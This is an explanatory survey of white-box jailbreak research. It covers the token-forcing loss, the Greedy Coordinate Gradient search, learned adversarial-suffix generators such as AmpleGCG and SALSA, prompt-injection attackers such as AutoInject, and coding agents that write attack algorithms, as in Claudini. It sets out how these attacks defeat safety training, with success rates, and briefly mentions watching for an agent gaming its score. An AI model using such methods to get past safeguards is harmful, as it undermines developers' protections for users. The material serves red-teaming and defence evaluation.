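# Using large language models to design white-box jailbreak attacks automatically

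## White-box jailbreaks and how a language model can help design them

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and training adjusts them.

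Most developers then put the model through safety training so that it refuses certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. A refusal is also predicted text, and safety training makes refusal more likely and compliance unlikely when a request is harmful. The model can often still write the compliant answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would normally refuse.

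People write many jailbreaks by hand. Others come from a computer search for a sequence of tokens, often unreadable, that makes the model likely to comply. The most direct searches use the model's weights. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to produce such sequences. In 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, began to write the search algorithms.

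### Safety training and open weights

The main method of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes these ratings as a flawed proxy for good behaviour because raters make mistakes and have biases. Developers therefore add adversarial training, in which they construct inputs that make the model fail, then train it to handle them. A model with extra training to resist attacks is called a hardened model. But developers can train only against failures they have examples of, so attackers look for others, developers patch those, and the cycle continues. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

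Because training leaves gaps, companies put further checks around the model. For instance, a safeguard model classifies another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. An attacker then has to get past both models.

Those outer checks work only while the company controls the system. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, whoever downloads it can switch off any safety tool that runs outside the model. Nobody can centrally monitor how it is then used. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, until it stops refusing. They have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models, and enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites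 an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best available models by only around three months on average.

Someone who can retrain an open-weight model has little need to jailbreak it. White-box jailbreaks matter when one party runs the model and another can only send it text. For example, a company may run an open-weight model on its own servers, or use an open-weight safeguard model to screen messages. An outsider cannot alter the company's copy, but can download an identical one, develop attacks on it, and send the company the ones that work. Inputs found on open models also sometimes succeed against closed ones. Defenders also use these attacks to measure how well a model resists an attacker who can inspect its internals.

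### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and levels of access

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows the attacker instead of the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who makes a proper request, asking a model to score a CV against the requirements of a job. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system but has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows that instruction.

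David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process separates an instruction from a passage that happens to contain one, whereas a database can keep commands strictly apart from stored data. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or mark which part of the input is data, but the underlying system still lacks the distinction. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way that database attacks are.

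People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on AI systems, treating a jailbreak as an attack by the main user and indirect prompt injection as an attack by a third party. It also notes an overlap, since planted text may use jailbreak techniques. For the search methods described below, both attacks involve finding tokens that make a chosen output likely, so one algorithm can serve for either.

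White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients, which anyone has with an open-weight model. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, as with a commercial chatbot. NIST defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few developers publish their training data in detail, so by that standard most attacks on open-weight models would be "gray-box". Jailbreak researchers generally call an attack white-box whenever the attacker has the weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need no inside knowledge, and gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

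### The token-forcing loss

A search needs a number to improve. Most white-box jailbreak searches use the token-forcing loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to output a chosen target text. Let the target be the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and let $c(x)$ be everything the model receives: the request, the adversarial suffix $x$ that the attacker adds to it, and the formatting that marks out the turns of a chat. The loss is

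$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big).$$

The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each target token, assuming the earlier target tokens are already in place.

Suppose the target is the greeting "good morning", with each word a single token. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 and gives "morning" a probability of 0.2 after "good". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69 and −1.61, so the loss is about 2.30. Equivalently, the whole greeting has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the negative logarithm of 0.1 is about 2.30. If another input raised the second probability to 0.8, the loss would fall to about 0.92 and the probability of the greeting would rise from 10% to 40%. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the greeting.

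The loss can fall for some time before the model's output changes, because many experiments have the model output its most probable token at every step. "Morning", with a probability of 0.2, then appears only if no other token is more probable.

The attacker must also choose a target output. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted the opening of a compliant reply. They reasoned that a model that has started to comply will probably continue, and found that it usually did. They chose not to target a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, so searching for one exact wording would be needlessly hard and the result would be useless for other requests. They also thought a single-token opening was too loose a target in text-only models, because a suffix could produce it by steering the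 model to an unrelated, harmless task.

This choice means that a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. A model can open with agreement and then refuse, or give a useless answer. A separate judge, which can be a rule, a model or a person, therefore checks the output and decides whether the attack succeeded.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Searching for tokens that jailbreak a language model is harder than altering an image to fool a classifier. With an image, an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient. The gradient is a set of numbers, computed from the weights, that measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A token can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced with a different token. This is largely why earlier attempts to find jailbreaks automatically had little success.

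Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which improves a suffix one token at a time. Ideally, it would try every possible replacement and keep the one that lowers the loss most, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a ten-token suffix, each step would take half a million runs of the model. GCG instead uses the gradient, which estimates in one computation how every possible replacement would affect the loss.

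The forecast is rough because it extends a straight line from the current token to another that may behave quite differently. GCG uses it only to suggest candidates, then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best replacement it has found at each step without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

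The GCG paper states that each of the method's ingredients had appeared before in some form. The most similar earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions. In a test that required the open model Vicuna to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%, with the same number of model runs per step. Two other earlier methods never succeeded. This result is relevant to the later work with coding agents. If a small change in how a search allocates its trials can more than triple its success rate, an agent that keeps trying small changes may make a lot of progress without any deep new idea.

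Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests, by adding up the losses over several requests and several open models. They then tested the suffixes on commercial systems to measure transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed on. The success rate was up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If they were right, the 84% is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models. All of these systems date from 2023, and the figures are of historical interest only.

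The search originated in work on simpler language systems. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to find short sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. One such attack cut accuracy on a class of questions about logical inference from 89.94% to 0.55%. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find out what a model already knows. Adding tokens found by the search to a film review enabled the model RoBERTa to classify the review as positive or negative with 91% accuracy and no further training, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. GCG applied AutoPrompt's procedure to models with safety training.

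GCG does not work well against every model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open-weight models with a standard set of harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The success rate was 62.6% for a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% for a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion. They think the rate fell because the search is harder on larger models. The evidence for this is weak, because the models come from three different companies with different training methods, and the team kept its searches short to save computation. A longer or better search might have succeeded more often against the largest model. Other researchers have proposed many improvements to GCG, and by 2026 more than thirty methods had been derived from it.

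### What the language model contributes

In GCG, the only language model is the one under attack, and the search is an ordinary program written by people. A second language model can help design attacks in several ways, which require different skills.

Researchers can run a search many times and train a language model on the suffixes it finds, as in AmpleGCG. The model can then generate new suffixes without searching, and in principle it may pick up regularities that no single search would reveal.

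A language model can also write the algorithm that finds the suffixes. *Claudini* (2026) uses a coding agent in an autoresearch loop, where the agent writes a search program, tests it against a score and revises it based on the result. The agent produces code rather than writing suffixes itself, and someone can later run that code on a model the agent never worked with.

The third option is to have a language model write persuasive prompts in ordinary language. An attacker model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply, and tries another wording or pretext. The resulting prompts are readable. Because this method needs only black-box access, it is a useful comparison for white-box methods, which have the same goal but use more information about the target.

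What the language model writes and how much access the attack requires can vary independently. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent revises an attack program, much as in *Claudini*, but the program generates ordinary-language prompts and has access only to its targets' outputs. *AutoRISE* classifies earlier methods of automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by whether they search over tokens, whole prompts or a collection of strategies described in words. In all of these methods, the surrounding program stayed as people had written it. An agent that edits the program can change how the attack is organised as well as what it sends.

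Each role also requires different evidence. A suffix generator has to produce suffixes that work on requests it wasn't trained on. An algorithm has to find good suffixes when run again on a new target text or a new model. If it does, that is evidence that the agent that wrote it is good at experimental programming, but only weak evidence about whether the agent could persuade a chatbot to answer a request it had refused.

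### Success rates, held-out tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack counts as successful. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 harmful requests, its ASR is 30%.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the judge. One simple rule counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When Tan and colleagues applied this rule to the small Qwen model, the ASR was 93.3%, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o was the judge. Disagreements this large appear throughout the literature.

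The other is the number of attempts. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance and none affected the others, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would give that result, since the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.93^10, or a little under 0.5. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some requests are harder than others. Still, a 7% success rate per attempt makes a model sound safer than a 50% success rate within ten attempts, even though both figures could describe the same model.

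A high ASR also means little if the attack was tested on the same cases used to develop it. Any search that tries enough variations will find some that exploit quirks of those particular cases. A held-out test guards against this by using cases or models that played no part in developing the attack. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found their sequences with one set of examples and measured the effect on another. In one experiment they also held out a whole model, which lost more accuracy than the two they had used for the search. This was good evidence that the attack exploited something the models had in common. Both precautions matter for an algorithm written by an agent, because new target texts show whether it works beyond the texts it was developed on, and new models show whether it depends on the peculiarities of one system.

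A defence that stops every attack in an existing collection may have been built, knowingly or not, around that collection. For example, a filter that rejects unreadable text would catch an ordinary GCG suffix and score very well against GCG. But attackers who knew about the filter would not send it such a suffix, and NIST notes that researchers have built attacks that must use natural-looking text. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for the particular defence under test, give a far better idea of how well the defence works.

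Security researchers learned from experience to insist on adaptive attacks. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak opponents in their designers' own evaluations and then failed against stronger ones. Designers of modern cryptography can often prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use. The case for a defence therefore rests on which attacks it has survived and how good they were. A successful attack proves that the defence can fail under the conditions of the test, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers lacked time or skill.

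For that reason, NIST wants people who propose a defence to try seriously to break it. It also acknowledges that this work is difficult and slow, and that evaluations suffer as a result. A researcher who has spent months building a defence has limited energy, and perhaps limited enthusiasm, for spending more months trying to break it. *Claudini* proposes using coding agents to do this work. If an agent can develop a tailored attack unattended, researchers no longer have a good reason to skip the test because of the labour involved.

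## Language models trained to produce adversarial suffixes

GCG runs a new search from scratch for each request, which takes anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. A generator trained on the results of earlier searches can produce suffixes for new requests in seconds, so the searches only need to be run once, to create the training data.

### Low loss without a jailbreak

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024), one of the first generators of this kind, came out of a study of the suffixes that GCG discards. GCG tests many candidates at each step but returns only the one with the lowest token-forcing loss. Liao and Sun tried the others on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. Many suffixes with a higher loss worked, and some with a very low loss failed. A lower loss improved the odds of success, but not reliably enough to justify keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss.

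A suffix can fail even when its total loss is low, because the loss adds up over all the target tokens, while the first token matters far more than the rest. In the low-loss failures that Liao and Sun examined, the loss on the first token was still high, so the model began with a refusal and kept refusing.

Suppose the target is 20 tokens long. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.99, for a loss of about 2.5. Another gives the first token 0.6 and each later token 0.85, for a loss of about 3.6. The first suffix has the lower loss but will probably fail, because its later probabilities are conditional on the first token already being in place. With the second suffix, every target token is the most probable one at its position, so a model that always picks the most probable token will produce the whole target.

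Any search scored by loss alone, including one that a coding agent writes, can therefore improve its score without producing more jailbreaks.

Liao and Sun also tested the candidate suffixes that GCG normally discards. On 30 requests, GCG's single best suffix jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat 20% of the time. When they kept every candidate and counted a request as jailbroken if any of them worked, the rate was 77%. This compares one attempt with a very large number of attempts, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the search. But each request that Llama 2 failed on had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, which is plenty to train a model on.

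### AmpleGCG

Liao and Sun trained a version of Llama 2 on pairs of a harmful request and a suffix that had worked on it during a GCG search. They tested the resulting generator, AmpleGCG, on 100 other requests. For 56 of these, every candidate suffix from a GCG search run on that request had failed. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of the requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and close to 100% against Vicuna-7B. Generating the 200 suffixes took about four seconds per request, not counting the searches that had supplied the training data.

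Only about 11 of the 200 suffixes worked on a typical request, and much of AmpleGCG's advantage over GCG came from the number of attempts. A single GCG suffix, optimised to work on many requests at once, succeeded on 39% of the test set. When Liao and Sun kept 257 suffixes from the same search and tried them all, they succeeded on 94%. AmpleGCG reached 99% with 257 attempts. On a second set of requests, which covered other kinds of harm and used different wording, the stored suffixes succeeded on 80%, while AmpleGCG reached 99% with somewhat fewer attempts. This suggests that the generator had learned something beyond the stored suffixes, but the improvement was smaller than a comparison of 39% with 99% implies.

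For closed models, Liao and Sun trained another version on suffixes they had optimised against four open models. With 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92% of 50 requests to the GPT-3.5 of the time. The 99% they reported for that model required an extra step. GPT-4 was much harder to jailbreak. The version succeeded on 6% of requests (three of 50) with 200 attempts each, and on 12% (six of 50) with 400.

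### Fewer attempts and readable suffixes

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao et al., October 2024) retrained the generator on many more suffixes, selected with a stricter judge. It also counted an attack as successful only if two judges agreed. Under that rule, the original AmpleGCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 attempts fell from 93% to 81%. The new generator reached 90% with 100 attempts and 95% with 200, while the original needed 200 attempts to reach 90%.

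Kumar and colleagues also found that learning ordinary language first helps a model generate gibberish suffixes. A generator that started from a pretrained Llama 2 reached 93% on their validation requests, compared with 78% for one with the same design but no pretraining. They suspect that pretraining helps the generator sort requests into types and match suffixes to each type.

The improvement on closed models was modest. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% on GPT-4 and from 16% to 18% on GPT-4o, a difference of one request out of 50. The generator failed on all 100 test requests against circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. Kumar and colleagues then tried all 520 requests in the collection and succeeded on 10, but the collection includes the 318 requests they had used for training.

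*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator to write readable suffixes in order to get past filters for unreadable text. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The generator proposes possible next words, and a search selects those that lower the loss while keeping the text natural. The generator then trains on the resulting suffixes, which improve as its proposals improve.

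AdvPrompter succeeded on 33% of test requests to Vicuna-7B with one attempt and 88% with ten. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 1% and 8%, although a version with extra preliminary training reached 12.5% and 46%. These figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ten-attempt rate for Vicuna-7B fell from 88% to 73%. *GASP* (2024), which presents a later suffix generator, criticises AdvPrompter for not adapting to the particular model under attack.

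Paulus and colleagues also used their generator for defence. They trained Vicuna-7B to refuse 2,000 of its prompts, which reduced the attack's success rate within six attempts from 82% to 4% when the generator was left unchanged. After they retrained the generator against the hardened model, its success rate rose to roughly a third of its original level.

### How much the training adds

If 100 attempts are allowed, a generator may not need to be very good. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that was not trained to produce attacks. GPT-2 generated an ordinary continuation of each harmful request, which was then used as the suffix. The table gives the success rates on Vicuna-7B.

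| Source of suffixes | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 27% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2, untrained | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| No suffix | 3% | 6% | 7% |

AdvPrompter's training roughly doubled the success rate of a single attempt, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 100 attempts. The judge was lenient because it looked for refusal phrases in roughly the first 30 tokens of the reply. Even so, GPT-2's 97% success rate means that a high success rate on Vicuna with many attempts is poor evidence that a generator has learned anything.

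Llama 2 is a better test of whether a generator learns from past suffixes. Against its 7B chat model, GPT-2's suffixes succeeded on about 4% of requests with 100 attempts, while AmpleGCG-Plus reached 90% under stricter judging. The two studies used different test requests, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless AmpleGCG-Plus learned something from the suffixes it was trained on.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injection suffixes, which make an AI agent carry out an attacker's instruction. Paulus and colleagues (2024) had found that reinforcement learning worked poorly for jailbreaks. One difficulty is that nearly all early attempts fail, and the attacker model gets no signal about which ones came close. Chen and colleagues used a second language model to compare each new suffix with the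 best one so far, so the attacker could learn even when both had failed. Their method, AutoInject, mostly trains a separate attacker for each task, so it works more like a search than like AmpleGCG.

On a set of banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, and its small attack model still succeeded in 91% without the training or the comparisons. The training and comparisons made more difference against the more robust GPT-5-nano, where they raised the success rate from 17% to 37%.

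Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, ran a more direct control. Their generator is a small neural network, rather than a large language model, trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes. It doesn't take the request as input, and its suffixes are meant to work on any request. This is plausible because Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that most GCG suffixes optimised for a single request also work on some others, though their strength varies a great deal.

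With 100 attempts per request, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 22% for the best version of AmpleGCG-Plus in the same test. But suffixes drawn at random from SALSA's own training data succeeded on 32%, so 10 points of its 23-point lead came from a better starting collection of suffixes. The other 13 points apparently came from learning, though some of that could be luck because the test had only 100 requests.

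SALSA also depends heavily on repeated attempts. Against Llama-2-13B-chat, its success rate was 96% with 100 attempts, 73% with 25 and 5% with one. A fixed 5% chance on every attempt would produce similar results. Rajput and Subramanyam infer from this that the generator covers a wide range of weak suffixes instead of repeating a few strong ones. A defender could therefore remove most of the threat by limiting repeated attempts.

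An attacker may not need a collection of old suffixes. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a passage instead of writing only from left to right. Given an answer, the model can therefore generate a prompt that might have led to it. Without any training in attacks, it generated prompts that succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests to three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, compared with 1% to 20% for GCG. These are whole prompts rather than suffixes, and the success rates again allow several attempts. Still, knowing in general which prompts go with which answers may help an attacker more than a record of what GCG found.

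### Newer targets

No one has properly tested whether learned suffix generators can jailbreak the leading models of late 2026. The early results come mainly from Llama 2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023, and *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most jailbreak studies had concentrated on these two. In the same paper's tests of a standard version of GCG on newer small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were remarkably robust, while Qwen 2.5 was highly vulnerable.

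The underlying searches still work on some newer open models. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), adding one GCG suffix to each request raised the success rate from 1.5% to 57% on Qwen3-8B, and from 6.5% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. GCG did poorly against GPT-OSS-20B, though. Tan and colleagues measured a success rate of only 12% even on requests for harmful code, where it did better. A generator trained on GCG's successes would have far fewer examples to learn from on a model like that.

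The most encouraging result for learned generators is SALSA's 100% success rate on each of three more recent open models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. Rajput and Subramanyam did not report how often these models comply with the same requests when there is no suffix, or when the suffix is random. These baselines matter when an attack gets 100 attempts, because Beetham and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B complied with 43% of one set of requests when they simply asked 100 times. The judge is also a concern, because one of the replies that Rajput and Subramanyam present as successes is a useless short program whose variables contain words copied from the suffix.

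The evidence on transfer is also mixed. Rajput and Subramanyam argue that their suffixes exploit weaknesses shared by different model families. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes on eight models and found that they transferred within model families but failed across them, especially on frontier models. The two studies used different suffixes for different attacks, so both may be right. SALSA's hardest closed target was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

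Prompt injection studies have used somewhat newer closed models. AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24% and 1.6% for the best handwritten attacks. Its suffixes developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded against Gemini-2.5-Flash in 2% of cases in one test and 56% in another that used different tasks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), another team trained a similar attacker but could not fully match AutoInject's published results with unreadable suffixes. Handwritten injections in plain language succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets, and the team switched to training its attacker mainly on plain-language examples.

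A generator's suffixes depend on the examples it has seen. Chen and colleagues noticed an odd pattern recurring in AutoInject's suffixes, which worked on up to 70 combinations of task and attack. They traced the pattern to the examples they had given the attacker model. About three-quarters of SALSA's training suffixes came from searches against a single small Gemma model. Rajput and Subramanyam expect that they will have to collect new suffixes and retrain as safety training changes, which would bring back some of the searching that a generator is supposed to avoid.

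## Experiments in which coding agents write the attack algorithm

A coding agent can write the search algorithm itself, whereas a suffix generator learns from suffixes that another search has already found. Researchers first tested agents on writing attacks against image classifiers, for which there was a decade of published defences to attack, and then against language models.

### Published defences of image classifiers

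An adversarial example is an image with small changes that a person would hardly notice but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Hundreds of papers propose defences against them, and later work has shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences are ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break such defences without human help.

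The agent receives 1,000 images and the code of a defence. It must return altered copies of the images, with no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The attack succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy falls below half of its normal level. Anyone can check this by running the classifier, so the benchmark avoids the disagreements between judges that complicate jailbreak research.

The benchmark contains 75 defences, of which 51 are real research code. To find them, the team started from 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 that described a distinct defence and came with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still failed after a few hours of work, usually because they depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The other 24 also come from the research literature, but were rewritten to be as short and clear as possible for a self-study course published by Google.

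When three leading models of the time were simply given the code and paper for each defence and asked for an attack, none wrote one that worked, even with eight attempts. The team then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. It gets the defence running, rewrites it so that gradients can be computed, tries one small change in the direction of the gradient, and then repeats that change many times.

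With this agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on the research defences, breaking 11 of the 51 (just over 21%), but it broke only 54% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on the exercises, breaking 18 of the 24 (75%), but broke only 13% of the research defences.

Most of the failures on research code had little to do with the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences. In 20 of those cases it never got the defence running in the required form, and in nine more it could not compute usable gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have learned in training, but the success rate hardly improved even when Carlini and colleagues gave the model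 the paper describing the attack.

The scores rose quickly. In a revised version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises, while their best ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how well agents could break the same defences in late 2026.

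### The loop in *Claudini*

Carlini and colleagues suggested that a later benchmark could cover defences against jailbreaks, although they thought the field was still young. A year later, in March 2026, Alexander Panfilov, Peter Romov, Igor Shilov and colleagues released *Claudini*, which they revised in November. The agent's task is much better defined than in *AutoAdvExBench*. The agent starts with working versions of more than 30 published attacks, a record of how well each one performed, and a program that computes its score, and it doesn't have to get abandoned code running again.

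In each round, the agent reads the existing code and results, thinks of a new search algorithm, and writes it as a program. It then runs the program on a computing cluster and reads the score, which is the average token-forcing loss on a small set of target texts. The team adapted this cycle from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in the same month, in which an agent repeatedly revises the code that trains a small language model.

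Every algorithm gets the same amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations on the target model. Without this limit, an agent could lower the loss just by searching for longer. The limit also allows a fair comparison between an algorithm that takes many steps with little computation each and one that takes a few steps with much more. The suffix length is also fixed.

The budget doesn't cover the agent's own thinking, which the team left unlimited. One run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200 and tested their programs on five data-centre GPUs.

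People still made many of the decisions. The team chose the problem, the score and the starting collection of attacks. It also decided when the agent should move to a new model and could step in if the agent got stuck or began to game the score.

Panfilov and colleagues think white-box attacks suit this kind of automation because the loss gives the agent frequent and precise feedback. Even when a new program produces no successful attacks, the agent can see from a slightly lower loss that the approach is promising. AutoRISE, the black-box counterpart, can't read a loss from the target, so Gautam and colleagues had to score each reply with a panel of three judge models. They rewrote the judges' instructions after the first version counted too many harmless replies as successes. The loss is easier to compute and more exact than the judges' scores, but it is a less direct measure of whether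 a jailbreak succeeded.

### Random tokens as targets

In the team's main experiment, the agent had to write algorithms that make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The input contained only the suffix and the chat formatting.

Using ordinary text as the target, instead of ten random tokens, would have made the test harder to interpret. If the target were "good morning", for example, a search could succeed by finding one of the many inputs that make a greeting natural, and an agent that knew the target could write a program that favours such inputs. Random tokens have no natural context and no meaning for the agent to exploit, so an algorithm that makes them likely has to be good at lowering the loss in general.

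The task is possible in principle, because the suffix is longer than the target and could contain an instruction to repeat the target, but none of the algorithms found such a suffix.

A random string is also harmless, so the model has little reason to refuse to produce it. The experiment therefore measures how well an algorithm searches, but does not directly measure how well it overcomes safety training. The team tested that separately, on a safeguard model and on models hardened against prompt injection.

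### Comparison with published methods

The team compared the agent's programs with 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, including GCG. Nine of these had parts designed specifically for jailbreaks. For example, some gave extra weight to the first token of the target, which Liao and Sun had found to matter most in whether Llama 2 refuses. The team removed or replaced such parts in seven of the nine, since they serve no purpose when the target is random. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a method that does badly in this comparison may therefore still be good at jailbreaks.

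The default settings of published methods may not suit a new task. Much of what the agent does is adjust settings, so comparing its programs with untuned methods would have given the agent an unfair advantage. The team therefore tuned the 25 best methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings by learning from earlier trials. The team ran 100 trials for each method, all on the model Qwen-2.5-7B.

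The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments, the first 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B, the next 44 on Llama-2-7B and the last 37 on Gemma-7B, with five random targets for each model. By its sixth experiment it had beaten the best of the tuned methods, which had a loss of 1.41 on the Qwen training targets. Its 82nd version reached a loss of 0.12.

The tenfold improvement applies only to those training targets. The next table gives the average loss on held-out targets. The last two models are also held out, since neither the agent nor Optuna worked on them.

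| Algorithm | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Held out: Gemma-2-2B | Held out: Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best published method, default settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best published method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
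| Agent, version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's two best programs have an average loss of 1.85, about a quarter less than the best tuned method. The gap varies a great deal between models. It is about eightfold on Qwen, but on Llama 2 both programs did slightly worse than GCG with its default settings, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model.

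The results on the two held-out models are mixed. On Llama-3-8B, the agent's two programs reached losses of 0.40 and 0.77, far below the 2.01 of the best tuned method. On Gemma-2-2B, a different tuned method reached 0.87, between the losses of the agent's two programs. ADC, a method published in 2024, had the lowest loss on that model, 0.27, without any tuning.

Tuning ADC with Optuna led to severe overfitting. ADC's loss on Qwen fell from 8.62 to 5.24, but the new settings raised its loss on each of the other four models, and its average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. The agent worked on three models and Optuna on only one, so part of the agent's lead may come from having more models to work on. Running Optuna on the same three models would have made the comparison fairer.

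The comparison also doesn't show how much the agent gained from being able to write code. Optuna can change only the numbers in an existing method, but it also lacks a language model's knowledge of programming and earlier research. Gautam and colleagues separated these factors for black-box attacks by using the same agent throughout and varying what it could edit. Late in the runs, its attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 46% of the time when it could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. This is better evidence that writing code helps, though for a different kind of attack.

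Tuning the settings of the original GCG, from 2023, brought its average loss on this task to 3.26, almost the same as the 3.23 of the best later method with default settings. Panfilov and colleagues argue that comparisons with untuned methods exaggerate how much a new attack contributes.

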